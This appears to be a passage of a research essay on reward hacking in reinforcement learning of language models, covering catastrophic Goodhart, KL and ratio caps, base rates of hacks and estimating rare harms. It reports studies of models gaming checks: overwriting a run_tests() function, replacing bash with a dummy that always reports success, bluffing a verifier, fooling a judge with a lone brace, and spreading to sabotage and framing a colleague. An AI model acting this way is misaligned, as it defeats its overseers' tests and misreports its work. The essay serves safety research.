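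Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. The guarantee a KL limit can provide depends on how quickly large errors become rare under the base model. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. If the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can have arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily small divergence from the base model.

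Suppose that under the base model, the probability that an output's error exceeds t is 1/t³ for every t above 1. An error above 1,000 then occurs in one output in a billion. A policy that raises this rate to 1%, and otherwise behaves like the base model, gains about 15 points of average proxy reward with a KL divergence from the base model of 0.15 nats. If the policy instead produces errors above a million in one output in 100,000, the gain is the same and the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats.

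The general proof works in the same way. Outputs with an error above t need a probability of only c/t to raise the average by about c. The KL cost is at most

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{1}{P(X>t)},$$

where P(X > t) is the probability of such an error under the base model. For a heavy-tailed error, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost approaches zero. If large errors were instead exponentially rare, with a probability of e⁻ᵗ, a gain of 10 points would cost about 10 nats at either threshold.

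If the true utility V is light-tailed, the policy's average V must approach the base model's as the divergence between them approaches zero. Such a policy can therefore score extremely well on the proxy while being hardly more useful than the base model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

Despite its name, the theorem describes a lost benefit, and harm requires a further assumption. In the example with errors above a million, the policy behaves like the base model in all but one in 100,000 attempts. If those exceptions are merely worthless, the developer has wasted a training run. They could be harmful if damage grows with the error. If an output with an error of x also did damage of x/2, V would no longer be light-tailed, and the same policy would lower the average true utility by about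 7.5 points. The policy could also be harmful if even one such output is unacceptable. A system used a million times a day would produce about ten of them daily, although the base model would almost never produce one.

Kwa and colleagues also don't claim that training must end this way. With an ordinary KL penalty, they think it more likely that the divergence and the proxy reward both grow, perhaps along with the true utility. They worry more about a fixed cap on the divergence. They argue that once the proxy reward is very large, a policy can raise it more by using the allowed divergence to exploit more extreme errors in the proxy than by using it to give better answers.

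### Bounded rewards, and what real reward models look like

The theorem doesn't apply directly to RLVR. A reward of 0 or 1 cannot contain an extreme error, so a policy cannot gain much from very rare outputs. By a standard inequality, a policy 0.0003 nats from the base model can raise its average 0/1 reward by at most about 1.2 percentage points. Kwa and colleagues recommend bounded rewards as one solution, but note that the bounds can create errors of their own. If a developer limits a stock-trading agent's reward to a fixed range, the agent has no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses.

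For rewards without such limits, they examined two open reward models, which are networks that score text by how much people would like it. One was a model with 1.4 billion parameters, and the other was Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. The smaller model's scores for random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model. This suggests that both sets of scores have light tails. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

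Because sampling rarely produces extreme scores, they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one they found was so improbable under the Llama model that using it in 1% of attempts would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence, and it would raise the average reward by only about 0.02. A better search might find something worse, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them. Still, these measurements give no sign that catastrophic Goodhart affects reward models of this kind.

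Light-tailed error is not enough for safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true utility, weakening the KL penalty raises the utility without limit. They think independence fails in practice, which would explain why Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw the true reward fall. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, utility is normally distributed and the error averages zero at every level of utility, but only mediocre outputs have any error, and their errors are large. Nearly all of the very highest scores then belong to mediocre outputs that the proxy overrates.

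Errors concentrated on rare outputs can do real harm even when the reward is bounded. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple model. The base model nearly always produces a good output, worth 0, but occasionally produces a bad one, worth −1. An automated judge wrongly scores bad outputs above the good one. Suppose 0.1% of the base model's outputs are bad and the judge scores them 1. The judge's average error on the base model's outputs is then only 0.002. But with a KL penalty of 1/7 per nat, the optimal policy produces bad outputs 52% of the time, at a divergence of 2.9 nats from the base model.

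Nothing in that policy is new, and the bad outputs keep the same relative proportions. Dandapanthula and colleagues respond by correcting the judge instead of tightening the limit. Experts label outputs from a distribution that gives extra weight to rare outputs a trained model might come to favor, and the developer uses those labels to revise the judge before training. This reduced reward hacking on clinical notes and a test of sycophancy, but the same correction with ordinary base-model outputs did not. Their theory assumes that the true reward is fairly close to the judge's, which they admit is usually impossible to verify.

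### Which of these problems a quantilizer shares

A ratio cap prevents unbounded gains from rare errors. If no output becomes more than 100 times as likely, the average size of the error is at most 100 times what it was under the base model. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for Rényi divergences, a family whose limit is the ratio cap. For a broad class of heavy tails, a fixed Rényi budget keeps the proxy reward finite where a KL budget does not. In its experiments, higher-order penalties also kept the proxy closer to the true reward than KL did. It cites *Catastrophic Goodhart* for the claim that reward-model scores have heavy tails, although that paper's measurements suggested they do not.

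A very strict quantilizer can lose the benefit of optimization. Kwa and colleagues consider an agent that picks at random among outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. They describe this as a possible model of satisficing, but the distribution is the same as a quantilizer's. If the proxy's error is independent of the true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average utility falls back to the base model's average as the threshold rises.

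Suppose half of the base model's outputs are useful, with a true utility of 1, and the rest have a utility of 0. Let the error again exceed t with probability 1/t³. A quantilizer that keeps the top 8% of outputs picks a useful one 77% of the time. With the top 1.2%, this falls to 66%, and with the top millionth it is barely above 50%, because scores that extreme are almost entirely the result of large errors. If the error were normally distributed, stricter selection would instead bring the share of useful outputs close to 100%.

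In this example, the quantilizer never does worse than the base model on average, because a useful output always has a better chance of passing the threshold. This result depends on the error being independent of the utility. If the highest-scoring outputs are harmful, the quantilizer will make them more likely, up to its cap.

A quantilizer has the same problem when the base model imitates people imperfectly, because its cap is relative to the base model and not to the people. If a base model falls silent in one episode out of 22,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can do so in up to 0.45% of episodes, even if the people never would. Provided the quantilizer chooses among whole conversations and not message by message, that is much better than a 10-nat budget, which would allow silence every time. But the quantilizer can't correct the base model's original rate of one in 22,000. Staying close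 to the base policy is more useful where that policy does reflect how rarely people do something. In the traffic simulator that Laidlaw and colleagues used, the reward hack was to stop cars indefinitely on on-ramps, which both human drivers and the base policy hardly ever did.

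## Whether reward hacks are amplified from the base model or newly found

The distinction between sharpening and expansion matters for safety mainly because it affects whether a developer can measure a reward hack's base rate in advance. If the base model occasionally produces the hack, the developer can estimate that rate and use it to bound the worst case. If the base model practically never produces it, tests won't find it, and the developer has no rate from which to calculate a bound.

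One rough test is to multiply the rate at which the base model produces the hack by the number of answers a training run samples before the hack becomes common. If the product is well above 1, the base model would have produced the hack in that many samples without any training, so training had something to amplify. If the product is far below 1, either the hack appeared by chance or training had already made it more likely.

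### A hack that began at one answer in a thousand

In December 2025, researchers published an experiment that makes this calculation possible. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a site for programming practice. Each prompt named the function that would evaluate the solution, run_tests(), without showing its code. The setup had a loophole, which the researchers did not tell the model about. If the model wrote its own run_tests(), it overwrote the real one and could pass with a function that checked nothing.

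Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. In every run, the hack became the dominant behavior within about 80 to 100 steps of GRPO. On separate test problems, 79% of the trained models' answers passed only the tests the models had written themselves and failed the real ones. Another 14% solved the problem but still replaced the test function. Some of the replacement functions returned immediately, some checked only the examples in the problem statement, and some printed results without checking them. The researchers varied the function's name in these tests, so the models had learned more than one memorized string. Models trained with the loophole closed almost never hacked.

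Each step sampled 256 answers, so 80 steps produced 20,480. Even if the rate had stayed at 0.09%, about 18 of those would have been hacks or attempted hacks. The base model could therefore already produce the hack, and reweighting was enough to make it dominant. Going from 0.09% to 93% multiplies the rate by about 1,030 and requires a KL divergence of at least 6.3 nats.

The 0.09% may come from a single answer, since the test set had 113 problems with ten answers to each, and one answer in 1,130 is 0.09%. If so, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.002% and 0.5%. At the bottom of that range, most runs would not have produced the hack in their first 80 steps. But hacking began to rise sharply at about the same time in all the runs, which would be unlikely for a hack that rare.

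This was reweighting, but it changed the relative frequencies of the successful answers. If the base model solves a problem 20% of the time, roughly its average on the training set, conditioning on success would raise a hacking rate of 0.09% to at most 0.45%. But if it can never solve the problem, a hack may be the only success, and conditioning on success would make hacking nearly certain. This may explain some of the 79%. The other 14% is harder to explain this way, because those answers were correct and gained nothing extra from the tampering. At least two thirds of the trained models' correct answers also replaced the test function.

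A KL budget of 5 nats for the whole answer would have allowed the behavior in 79% of answers, while a ratio cap of 100 would have allowed it in 9%. Keeping it below 1% would take a ratio cap of about 11 or a KL budget of about 0.015 nats. So a KL budget of ordinary size barely limits a hack, even one whose base rate is quick to measure.

The researchers also tried to stop the hack with a perfect detector. Penalizing every flagged answer kept hacking near zero. When they instead excluded the flagged answers from training updates, hacking still rose gradually to 0.9%. Answers that both solved the problem and tampered with the tests had remained in the training data, and they became more common. Apparently, a hack can become more common even when no example of it is reinforced, as long as a similar behavior is rewarded.

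### How rare a hack can be

Prime Intellect, which sells reinforcement learning services, tested the effect of rarity by planting artificial hacks. In its *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a model with 1 billion parameters wrote stories about an ancient forest, and a hidden part of the reward was for using one particular word. Each run rewarded a different word and sampled 128 stories per step.

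| Rewarded word | Rate before training | Expected appearances in the first 10 steps | Steps until half the stories contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 100 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 20 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 6 | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 4 | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 2 | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Prime Intellect's experiment didn't test hacks rare enough to support its conclusion that rarity can slow a hack but never make it safe. All the rates match whole numbers out of 640, which suggests that "Tuesday" appeared in one of 640 stories before training. A word that appeared once in a million stories would turn up in only about 1.3% of runs of this length, and the other runs would have nothing to amplify. Prime Intellect itself lists a nonzero starting probability among the conditions for hacking.

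The closest case to a newly found hack is in EleutherAI's post on early indicators, though it involved fine-tuning on written examples rather than reinforcement learning. GPT-OSS-20b was trained on examples of some kinds of exploit and then tested on problems that allowed other kinds. For four of those other kinds, about 4,000 attempts at each of the first three checkpoints produced no successes. Later in training, the model succeeded in 33% to 44% of attempts, although its training included no examples of any of the four. These exploits may not have been entirely new to the model, because zero successes in 4,000 attempts is compatible with a success rate of one in 1,300, and the problems contained hints about how to exploit them.

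Most of the earliest exploits in that experiment looked like accidents. At one early checkpoint, 62.5% of exploits followed reasoning with no word such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass", compared with 16.7% at a later checkpoint. This complicates the idea of a base rate, because careless code that happens to fool a checker earns the same reward as a deliberate attempt to fool it. Accidental exploits could be common enough to measure while deliberate ones were still too rare to find.

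Models trained with reinforcement learning don't always learn the hacks available to them. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many attempts to train Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on exploitable coding problems. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. A larger Qwen model, after fine-tuning on examples, could exploit about 35% of problems with unfamiliar loopholes when asked to, but fewer than 5% when not asked. Training amplifies what a model does under the training prompt rather than everything it can do, so a developer would need to measure the base rate of hacking under that prompt.

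Other runs have turned up hacks that their designers did not expect. In 2026, another group trained two large open models, GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5, on a wide range of hackable programming tasks without describing any hack to them. In one environment, where many of the tests could not be overwritten or special-cased, GPT-OSS learned to replace bash, the program that runs commands, with a dummy that always reports success. This hack takes several deliberate steps and looks more like the rare plans built from common parts that the expansion hypothesis predicts. Without a base rate for it, though, the example fits either hypothesis. Rogero (2026) finds in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways. If more sophisticated hacks need more steps, the complete hacks may be rarer in the base model and harder to rule out by testing it.

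Even an accurate base rate is a poor guide to when a hack will take over. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on LeetCode problems, most of them with the run_tests() loophole, and measured the step at which at least half of the sampled answers were hacks. A model that hacked more often at the start sometimes took longer to reach that point. Sampling more answers per problem made hacks take over sooner, probably because a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare hack. Putting easy problems first also tended to make hacks take over sooner, perhaps because it left the hard problems together at the end, where honest successes were too rare to compete.

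In a smaller set of runs, the checker used only the examples printed in the problem. Before training, most answers that passed only those examples were ordinary wrong solutions, and clear hardcoding of the expected outputs was much rarer. Hardcoding still came to dominate, so a developer who had measured only the most common failure before training would have missed it.

Deng and colleagues also built a simulator that tracks how likely the model is to solve, hack or otherwise fail each problem. It starts from the measured log-odds and shifts them after each batch of answers, using effects learned from other runs. For training set-ups it had not seen, its predicted median takeover time was off by 11.3% on average. The simulator treats training as reweighting. Where sampling found no hacks on a problem, it substitutes a small positive probability, which can then grow. Its accuracy is decent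 evidence that reweighting describes these loopholes well. But it has a single fixed category for hacks, so it could not represent the discovery of a new kind of hack.

### Hacks that earlier training supplies

One source of a base model's hacks is the output of other models. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in two files. One holds the numbers, the target and a blank for the solution, and the other holds the test. A model can solve the puzzle by filling in the blank, or cheat by changing the target or making the test always return True.

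When the researchers trained eight off-the-shelf models with reinforcement learning, without fine-tuning them first, only two learned to hack. The others got better at the puzzle. The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping every solution that passed the test. About 187 of these (1.2%) passed by cheating. After this fine-tuning, the models still hacked at a rate near zero, but several began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, hacked more than 96% of the time in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B never learned to hack, so the examples were not enough for every model.

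The concentration of bad examples seems to matter more than their number. With 187 among 15,599, Llama-3.2-3B hacked less than 20% of the time. With 100 among 2,000, it ended at about 80%. (The second experiment held the size of the dataset fixed and varied only the share of hacks. Higher shares generally brought an earlier start.)

Fine-tuning also affected which hack the models used. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test, as o4-mini sometimes had. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, left the test unchanged and changed the target to a number it could reach. Both outcomes fit the amplification view. In the first, the hack can be traced to a few dozen lines in each of 187 documents that a standard filter had let through.

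Here too, the measured departure depends on the reference model. If the fine-tuned model imitated its examples exactly, it would hack 1.2% of the time. Raising that rate to 96% would mean amplifying it by a factor of only 80, a departure of about 4.1 nats. The departure could be far larger if measured from the model before fine-tuning.

A model can also learn a hack from written descriptions. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained models on coding tasks from the company's production environments. They either described the hacks in the prompt or first trained the model on invented documents about the hacks. Anthropic reportedly had great difficulty getting Claude to find the hacks without one of these aids. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute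 with open models. They used about 70,000 invented documents, such as news articles and blog posts, that described three ways to cheat on programming tests.

The models learned about the hacks from the documents but mostly didn't become more inclined to use them unless the prompt gave mild encouragement. Both Olmo models nevertheless learned to hack reliably during reinforcement learning with no hints in the prompt, although two GPT-OSS models did not. The comparison runs closed the loopholes, so they can't show whether Olmo would have found the hacks without the documents. Still, testing how often the models hacked after reading the documents but before reinforcement learning would have given little warning that the Olmo models would later hack reliably.

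When the prompt described the hacks and asked the models not to use them, all four models still learned to hack under most of the KL penalties that Golechha and colleagues tried. The strongest penalty had a coefficient of 0.02. Making a one-in-a-thousand behavior certain requires a KL divergence of 6.9 nats, so even if that coefficient applied to the divergence of the whole output, the penalty would be 0.14, compared with a reward of 4 for passing the tests.

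Hacking that training has removed can also return quickly. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), 80 steps of training on the true reward reduced a model's hacking rate to 3%. When the flawed reward was restored, the rate reached 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. Part of the difference must come from the model already hacking 3% of the time, but a separate measure of how readily it could still be led to exploit the reward had stayed high throughout. A low hacking rate therefore has to be interpreted alongside the model's training history.

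### When a hack beats honest work

Once a run has sampled a hack, how quickly it spreads depends on how easily the model can improve at the visible task. Prime Intellect varied the difficulty of a writing task while giving a hidden reward for the word "silver". The word reached half of the answers after 38 steps when the visible task was practically impossible, and after 77 steps when the model could steadily improve at it. Forbidding the letter v, which rules out "silver", made the hacking worse because it also made the visible task harder, and the model abandoned that task and collected the hidden reward.

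Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive a condition for the simplest version of this competition. A model has to say whether a program is correct. The answer "correct" pays b without any check. The answer "buggy" pays r, but only if the model supplies an input on which the program really fails, which it manages with probability p. On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always pays, and an honest attempt pays pr on average. GRPO favors whichever answer pays more on average, so honesty should survive when

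$$\frac{p\,r}{b} > 1.$$

For one of the tested models, p was 0.735 before reinforcement learning, so an honest success needed at least 1.36 times the bluff's reward. In the date function example, the early exit and the honest repair both receive a reward of 1. The ratio is then p, so the hack has the higher expected reward unless honest repairs always succeed.

The full condition replaces the 1 with 1 + κ, where κ measures the effect of programs that really are correct. Reinforcing the answer "correct" on those programs makes the bluff more likely on others. This effect is strongest early in training, so some runs shifted abruptly toward bluffing before honesty recovered.

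In seven sets of experiments, with models of up to about 4 billion parameters, no run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse, meaning honesty of 20% or less. When pr/b was slightly below 1, the outcome depended on whether honest attempts improved fast enough. On a logic task with pr/b of 0.95, all four runs with a real checker ended with honesty between 68% and 85%. Four other runs had the same base model, initial rate of bluffing and initial average reward, but their reward was random, so getting better at the task did not increase it, and all four collapsed.

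Increasing the reward for honesty helps only up to a point. At a ratio of 3, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. The bluff in these experiments is also a standard answer to the question, so the results bear on whether training favors a hack it has already found, not on whether it can find a rare one.

The same comparison explains why hacking grew in one run of the LeetCode experiment despite a detector with 90% accuracy. The detector removed the reward for passing, worth 3, from most hacks but left the 0.5 for correct formatting. A hack therefore earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average, while an honest but wrong answer earned 0.5.

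A more general account in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* shows why no single starting rate can settle the outcome. Let a be the share of answers the checker accepts, and h the share of accepted answers that are hacks, so that a(1 − h) is the share of answers that are really correct. Correctness falls while the reward rises when

$$a\,\frac{dh}{dt} > (1-h)\,\frac{da}{dt},$$

that is, when the shift toward hacks costs more than the growth in accepted answers brings in. In its simulations, models with the same initial a and h could go in opposite directions. The difference lay in the rejected answers: moving away from them could also mean moving toward the hacks, or away from them.

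### Whether hacking spreads to other misbehavior

The bounds model harm as a single event with one base rate, but learning to hack could also change how a model behaves when there is no reward to gain. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models that learned to hack Anthropic's coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated evaluations, for example by sabotaging work and cooperating with malicious users.

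The open replication found this only sometimes. After training on documents and then on hackable tasks, one 7-billion-parameter Olmo model gave misaligned responses 12.8% of the time overall. Most of these came from a single evaluation, in which the model could frame a colleague and did so 65% of the time. A comparison model trained with the loopholes closed also drifted toward misalignment, which makes it harder to attribute the misalignment to hacking. In two of the four models, training on the documents raised the misalignment score before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues did not see this effect.

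The group that trained GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 used no documents and found even less general misconduct. Both models hacked more often on unfamiliar programming tasks but showed essentially no new misbehavior on the evaluations that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used. The group also added a prompt that called hacking profoundly unsafe, hoping that disobeying it would corrupt the model more widely, but this changed almost nothing. The documents may be what links hacking to a malicious character, though the models and tasks also differed. So far, there is good evidence that hacking spreads to similar tasks, but whether it spreads to general misconduct seems to depend on conditions that nobody has identified.

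A KL penalty may also change how visible the hacking is. Golechha and colleagues found that, with a coefficient of 0.02, their 32-billion-parameter Olmo model more often reasoned its way toward an honest algorithm and then submitted a hack. One possible reason is that a KL penalty adds up over unusual tokens, so it penalizes a page of reasoning about cheating more than a short hack after ordinary reasoning. If so, the penalty would discourage the model from describing the hack more than from using it.

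If hacking does spread, the rough test of multiplying a base rate by the number of samples fails for the harms that matter most. A coding run never samples an attempt to frame a colleague, so no reward reinforces one. A ratio cap or a KL budget applies to any event, so in principle it covers such an act, but only on prompts where someone enforces it. Developers apply these penalties on the training prompts, and a model can stay close to its base on all of those while moving far from it on others.

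## Whether the base rate of harm and the divergence can be measured

Every bound on harm depends on how often the base model commits the harm and how far the trained policy has moved from it. Neither is enough alone. When Deng and colleagues reordered the same training problems, the best orders let training run almost twice as long before hacks took over, even though the base rate of hacking was the same.

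A developer can estimate the base rate of harm by sampling from the base model, and the divergence by comparing the probabilities that the base and trained models give to the same outputs. But sampling can't establish the very low base rates that a typical KL budget requires, and the divergence recorded in a training log usually isn't the one used in the bounds.

### How many clean samples a bound needs

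Suppose a developer draws N independent outputs from the base model and finds no harm in any of them. If the true rate of harm were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^N, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/N. So the developer can say only that the rate is below about 3/N, with 95% confidence. A single harmful output would raise the limit to about 4.7/N.

To keep the rate of a harm below 1% after a thousandfold amplification, the base rate must be below one in 100,000. Establishing that takes about 300,000 samples in which the harm never occurs. The table shows the same calculation for other limits.

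| Limit on the trained policy | Base rate that keeps harm below 1% | Clean samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification factor of at most 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Amplification factor of at most 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Mean squared ratio of at most 50 | 1 in 500,000 | 1.5 million |
| KL divergence of at most 0.1 nats | 1 in 6 million | 18 million |
| KL divergence of at most 1 nat | about 10⁻⁴⁶ | about 10⁴⁶ |
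| KL divergence of at most 5 nats | about 10⁻²²⁰ | about 10²²⁰ |

The last row is extreme because a policy that commits a harm 1% of the time uses only about 0.01 × ln(0.01/p) nats to do so, which reaches 5 nats only when ln(1/p) is about 506. A developer therefore can't certify a 1% limit from a 5-nat budget alone, however much testing they do.

Testing the trained policy directly takes far fewer samples, since 300 with no harm would establish the same 1% limit. Testing the base model instead makes sense if the developer wants an answer before training or suspects that the trained policy behaves differently during testing. A ratio cap that holds in deployment covers the second case because it limits the harm whether or not any appears in tests.

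The count also depends on the grader. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely next token. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, at least one was harmful for 74% of requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

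Some of this rise could come from the judge, which was itself a language model. With 10,000 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would mark 63% of requests as harmful. Olmo's rate was 17.9%, so the judge's error rate can't have been that high for every model. But measuring rare harms requires a judge that wrongly flags safe answers less often than the harms occur.

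Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a base rate measured for one wording may not hold for another. A developer who samples prompts as they occur in deployment can still bound the average rate of harm, because a ratio cap applies to averages too. But an average base rate of one in 100,000 could come from a rate of one in 100 on a thousandth of the prompts, and a thousandfold cap would allow a harmful answer every time on those prompts.

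Harms that nobody has listed are a more basic problem. Adding harms to the list takes little extra effort, because the developer can count an output as harmful if it shows any listed harm, and the 3/N limit then applies to their combined rate. But if the grader checks only for early exits and edited tests, 300,000 clean samples don't measure how often a patch defeats the tests some other way.

Sampling before training can be quite informative about listed hacks that are common enough to measure. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied 14 known hacks for fooling an AI judge of mathematics answers, such as replying with a lone opening brace. Their small model used a hack in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and unaltered models did not learn to exploit the judge. So they planted the hacks through fine-tuning, measured each one's new rate from 4,000 samples per model and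 problem set, and multiplied that rate by how often the judge accepted the hack. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the hack with the highest product took hold first.

The product was worse at predicting later hacks. Lyu and colleagues also did six runs with only two planted tricks each, and in three of them the second trick eventually replaced the first. The second trick's starting product had been lower than that of any trick that took hold in the main runs, so a developer might have dismissed it.

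### Estimating rates too low to count

Importance sampling can estimate how often the base model produces a rare harm without sampling from that model until the harm appears. The developer instead samples from a second model, q, that produces the harm often. Each harmful output y counts as p(y)/q(y), where p(y) is its probability under the base model and q(y) is its probability under q, and each harmless output counts as 0. The average over all the outputs drawn is correct in expectation if q can produce every harmful output that the base model can.

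The second model, q, may almost never produce the harmful outputs that are most common in the base model. Suppose the base model exits the tests early once in 10,000 patches and overwrites the test file once in a million, while q overwrites the file half the time but exits early only once in ten million patches. A thousand samples from q will almost certainly contain no early exits, so they will put the base model's rate of harm at about one in a million, roughly a hundred times too low. The estimate is still correct on average, because any early exit that did appear would count as 1,000.

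Angell and colleagues built their second models by adding a vector to the base model's internal activations that made harmful answers more likely. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) instead adjusted the model's weights, and estimated events as rare as one in a billion. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 billion outputs to measure an event that rare to within 10%. After training the second model, Yang and colleagues used 128 samples per estimate. For events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of the estimates typically fell within a factor of about 15 of the true value.

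These events were much simpler than a reward hack. Most consisted of one particular token appearing in a text of at most 50 tokens, which let Yang and colleagues calculate the true probability separately. The models had at most 2.6 billion parameters. When the event was three tokens appearing in any order, the method reduced computation by at most a factor of 11, after counting the computation used for training. They also had to specify each event in advance and supply a signal to guide the search. As they point out, even well-behaved weights on the sampled outputs don't guarantee that the method has covered the outputs it never sampled.

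EleutherAI tried importance sampling on real coding exploits, in the experiment where GPT-OSS-20b was fine-tuned on some kinds of exploit and tested on others. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on the test problems paired with exploits, with no reasoning in between. When they let this copy reason before answering, it often reasoned about how to cheat. They gave the opening words of that reasoning to the original model, let it finish, and weighted each exploit by how likely the original model was to write those words itself.

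They could check the estimates against ordinary sampling.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 15 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻³ |
| 25 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻² |
| 44 | 1.2 × 10⁻² | 6.6 × 10⁻² |

Through checkpoint 15, the estimates were two to five orders of magnitude too low, probably because most early exploits were accidents, whereas the borrowed openings were about cheating from the start. The estimates became roughly accurate only once exploits were common enough to count directly.

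An error this large would invalidate a safety bound. With a thousandfold ratio cap, the upper bound on exploits would be three in a million attempts if calculated from the estimate at checkpoint 1, but 29% of attempts if calculated from the measured rate.

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. For each kind of exploit, EleutherAI fitted a line to the estimates from the first few checkpoints and used its slope to predict whether the exploit rate would ever exceed 10%. All six cases that crossed this threshold ranked above all ten that didn't. When Claude, another language model, wrote the openings, the ranking was no better than chance.

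Eight of the ten negative cases came from models that had never trained on exploits, so the method mostly had to distinguish those models from the one that had. EleutherAI considers this much easier than predicting which exploits will emerge within a single reinforcement learning run. Fine-tuning also gave smoother learning curves than reinforcement learning does, and smoother curves are easier to extrapolate. The copy trained on examples of the exploits it was meant to detect, so the method offers little help with hacks that nobody has thought of.

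### What a logged divergence leaves out

A developer who has both models can estimate the total KL divergence fairly easily. In one method, which Yang and colleagues describe, the developer has the trained policy write an output, computes the divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position, and adds these up. The average of these sums over many outputs estimates the divergence for the whole output, which Cohen and colleagues advise developers to limit.

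Training logs often report the average divergence per token instead. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, used GRPO to train VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, to refuse harmful requests. The logged divergence from the starting model stayed below about 0.0019 nats per token, or as much as 1.5 nats in total for answers of 750 to 790 tokens. That total would be enough for a policy to commit a harm in about 14% of its answers when the starting model commits it in one in a million.

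Even the figure of 1.5 nats is rough. For each token, the training program logged e^δ − δ − 1, where δ is the log of the token's probability under the starting model minus the log of its probability under the trained one. This averages to the KL divergence if the tokens are sampled from the trained model's distribution. The run instead sampled from a version of that distribution that favored likely tokens and dropped the least likely ones, so Latif and colleagues treat the logged value as a diagnostic, not an unbiased estimate.

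An appendix to their paper explains what a valid KL figure would establish. If the average divergence over a fixed distribution of prompts is at most κ nats, Pinsker's inequality gives

$$|\pi(H) - p(H)| \le \sqrt{\kappa/2}.$$

This bound requires no estimate of the base rate, because it limits how much the rate of harm can change. But it is informative only when the divergence κ is small. A divergence of 0.0002 nats limits the change to one percentage point, while 2 nats or more allows any change. Mistakenly using the per-token figure of 0.0019 nats would give a limit of about 3 points, but the total of 1.5 nats gives a limit of 87 points.

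The inequality also applies only to the context in which the divergence was measured. Latif and colleagues trained with a system prompt that told the model to refuse harmful requests, then tested it without that prompt. The logged divergence covers only the context with the system prompt, so they conclude it doesn't bound the change in unsafe behavior in ordinary chat. For small changes to the weights, the logged divergence depends on how much those changes affect the model's answers to the training prompts. A change that matters only when the safety prompt is absent can be large and still add almost nothing to the logged divergence.

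In this case, the unsafe rate in ordinary chat barely changed, from 15.44% to 15.25%. Accuracy on 200 mathematics problems fell from 93% to 88%, mostly because the model more often failed to give a final answer. That drop could be due to chance (p = 0.052), but the low figure in the log is not evidence that it was.

Averaging over prompts also hides large departures from the base model. A policy with a mean divergence of 0.01 nats could be 20 nats from the base model on one prompt in 2,000 and identical to it on the rest. A divergence of 20 nats is enough to make a behavior certain on a prompt where the base model had a one-in-485-million chance of producing it. A developer who checked 1,000 randomly chosen prompts would have a 61% chance of missing every prompt where the two models differ.

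The quantities that give tighter bounds than the KL divergence are harder to measure. If training raises the probability of a harm from one in a trillion to one in 10,000 and changes nothing else, it adds less than 0.002 nats to the KL divergence but raises the mean squared ratio from 1 to about 10,000. A sample of 1,000 outputs from the trained policy has a 90% chance of containing no example of the harm, in which case the developer would estimate the mean squared ratio at about 1. Yang and colleagues describe a similar problem with a chi-squared divergence in their method, where a finite batch is least likely to include the outputs that contribute most.

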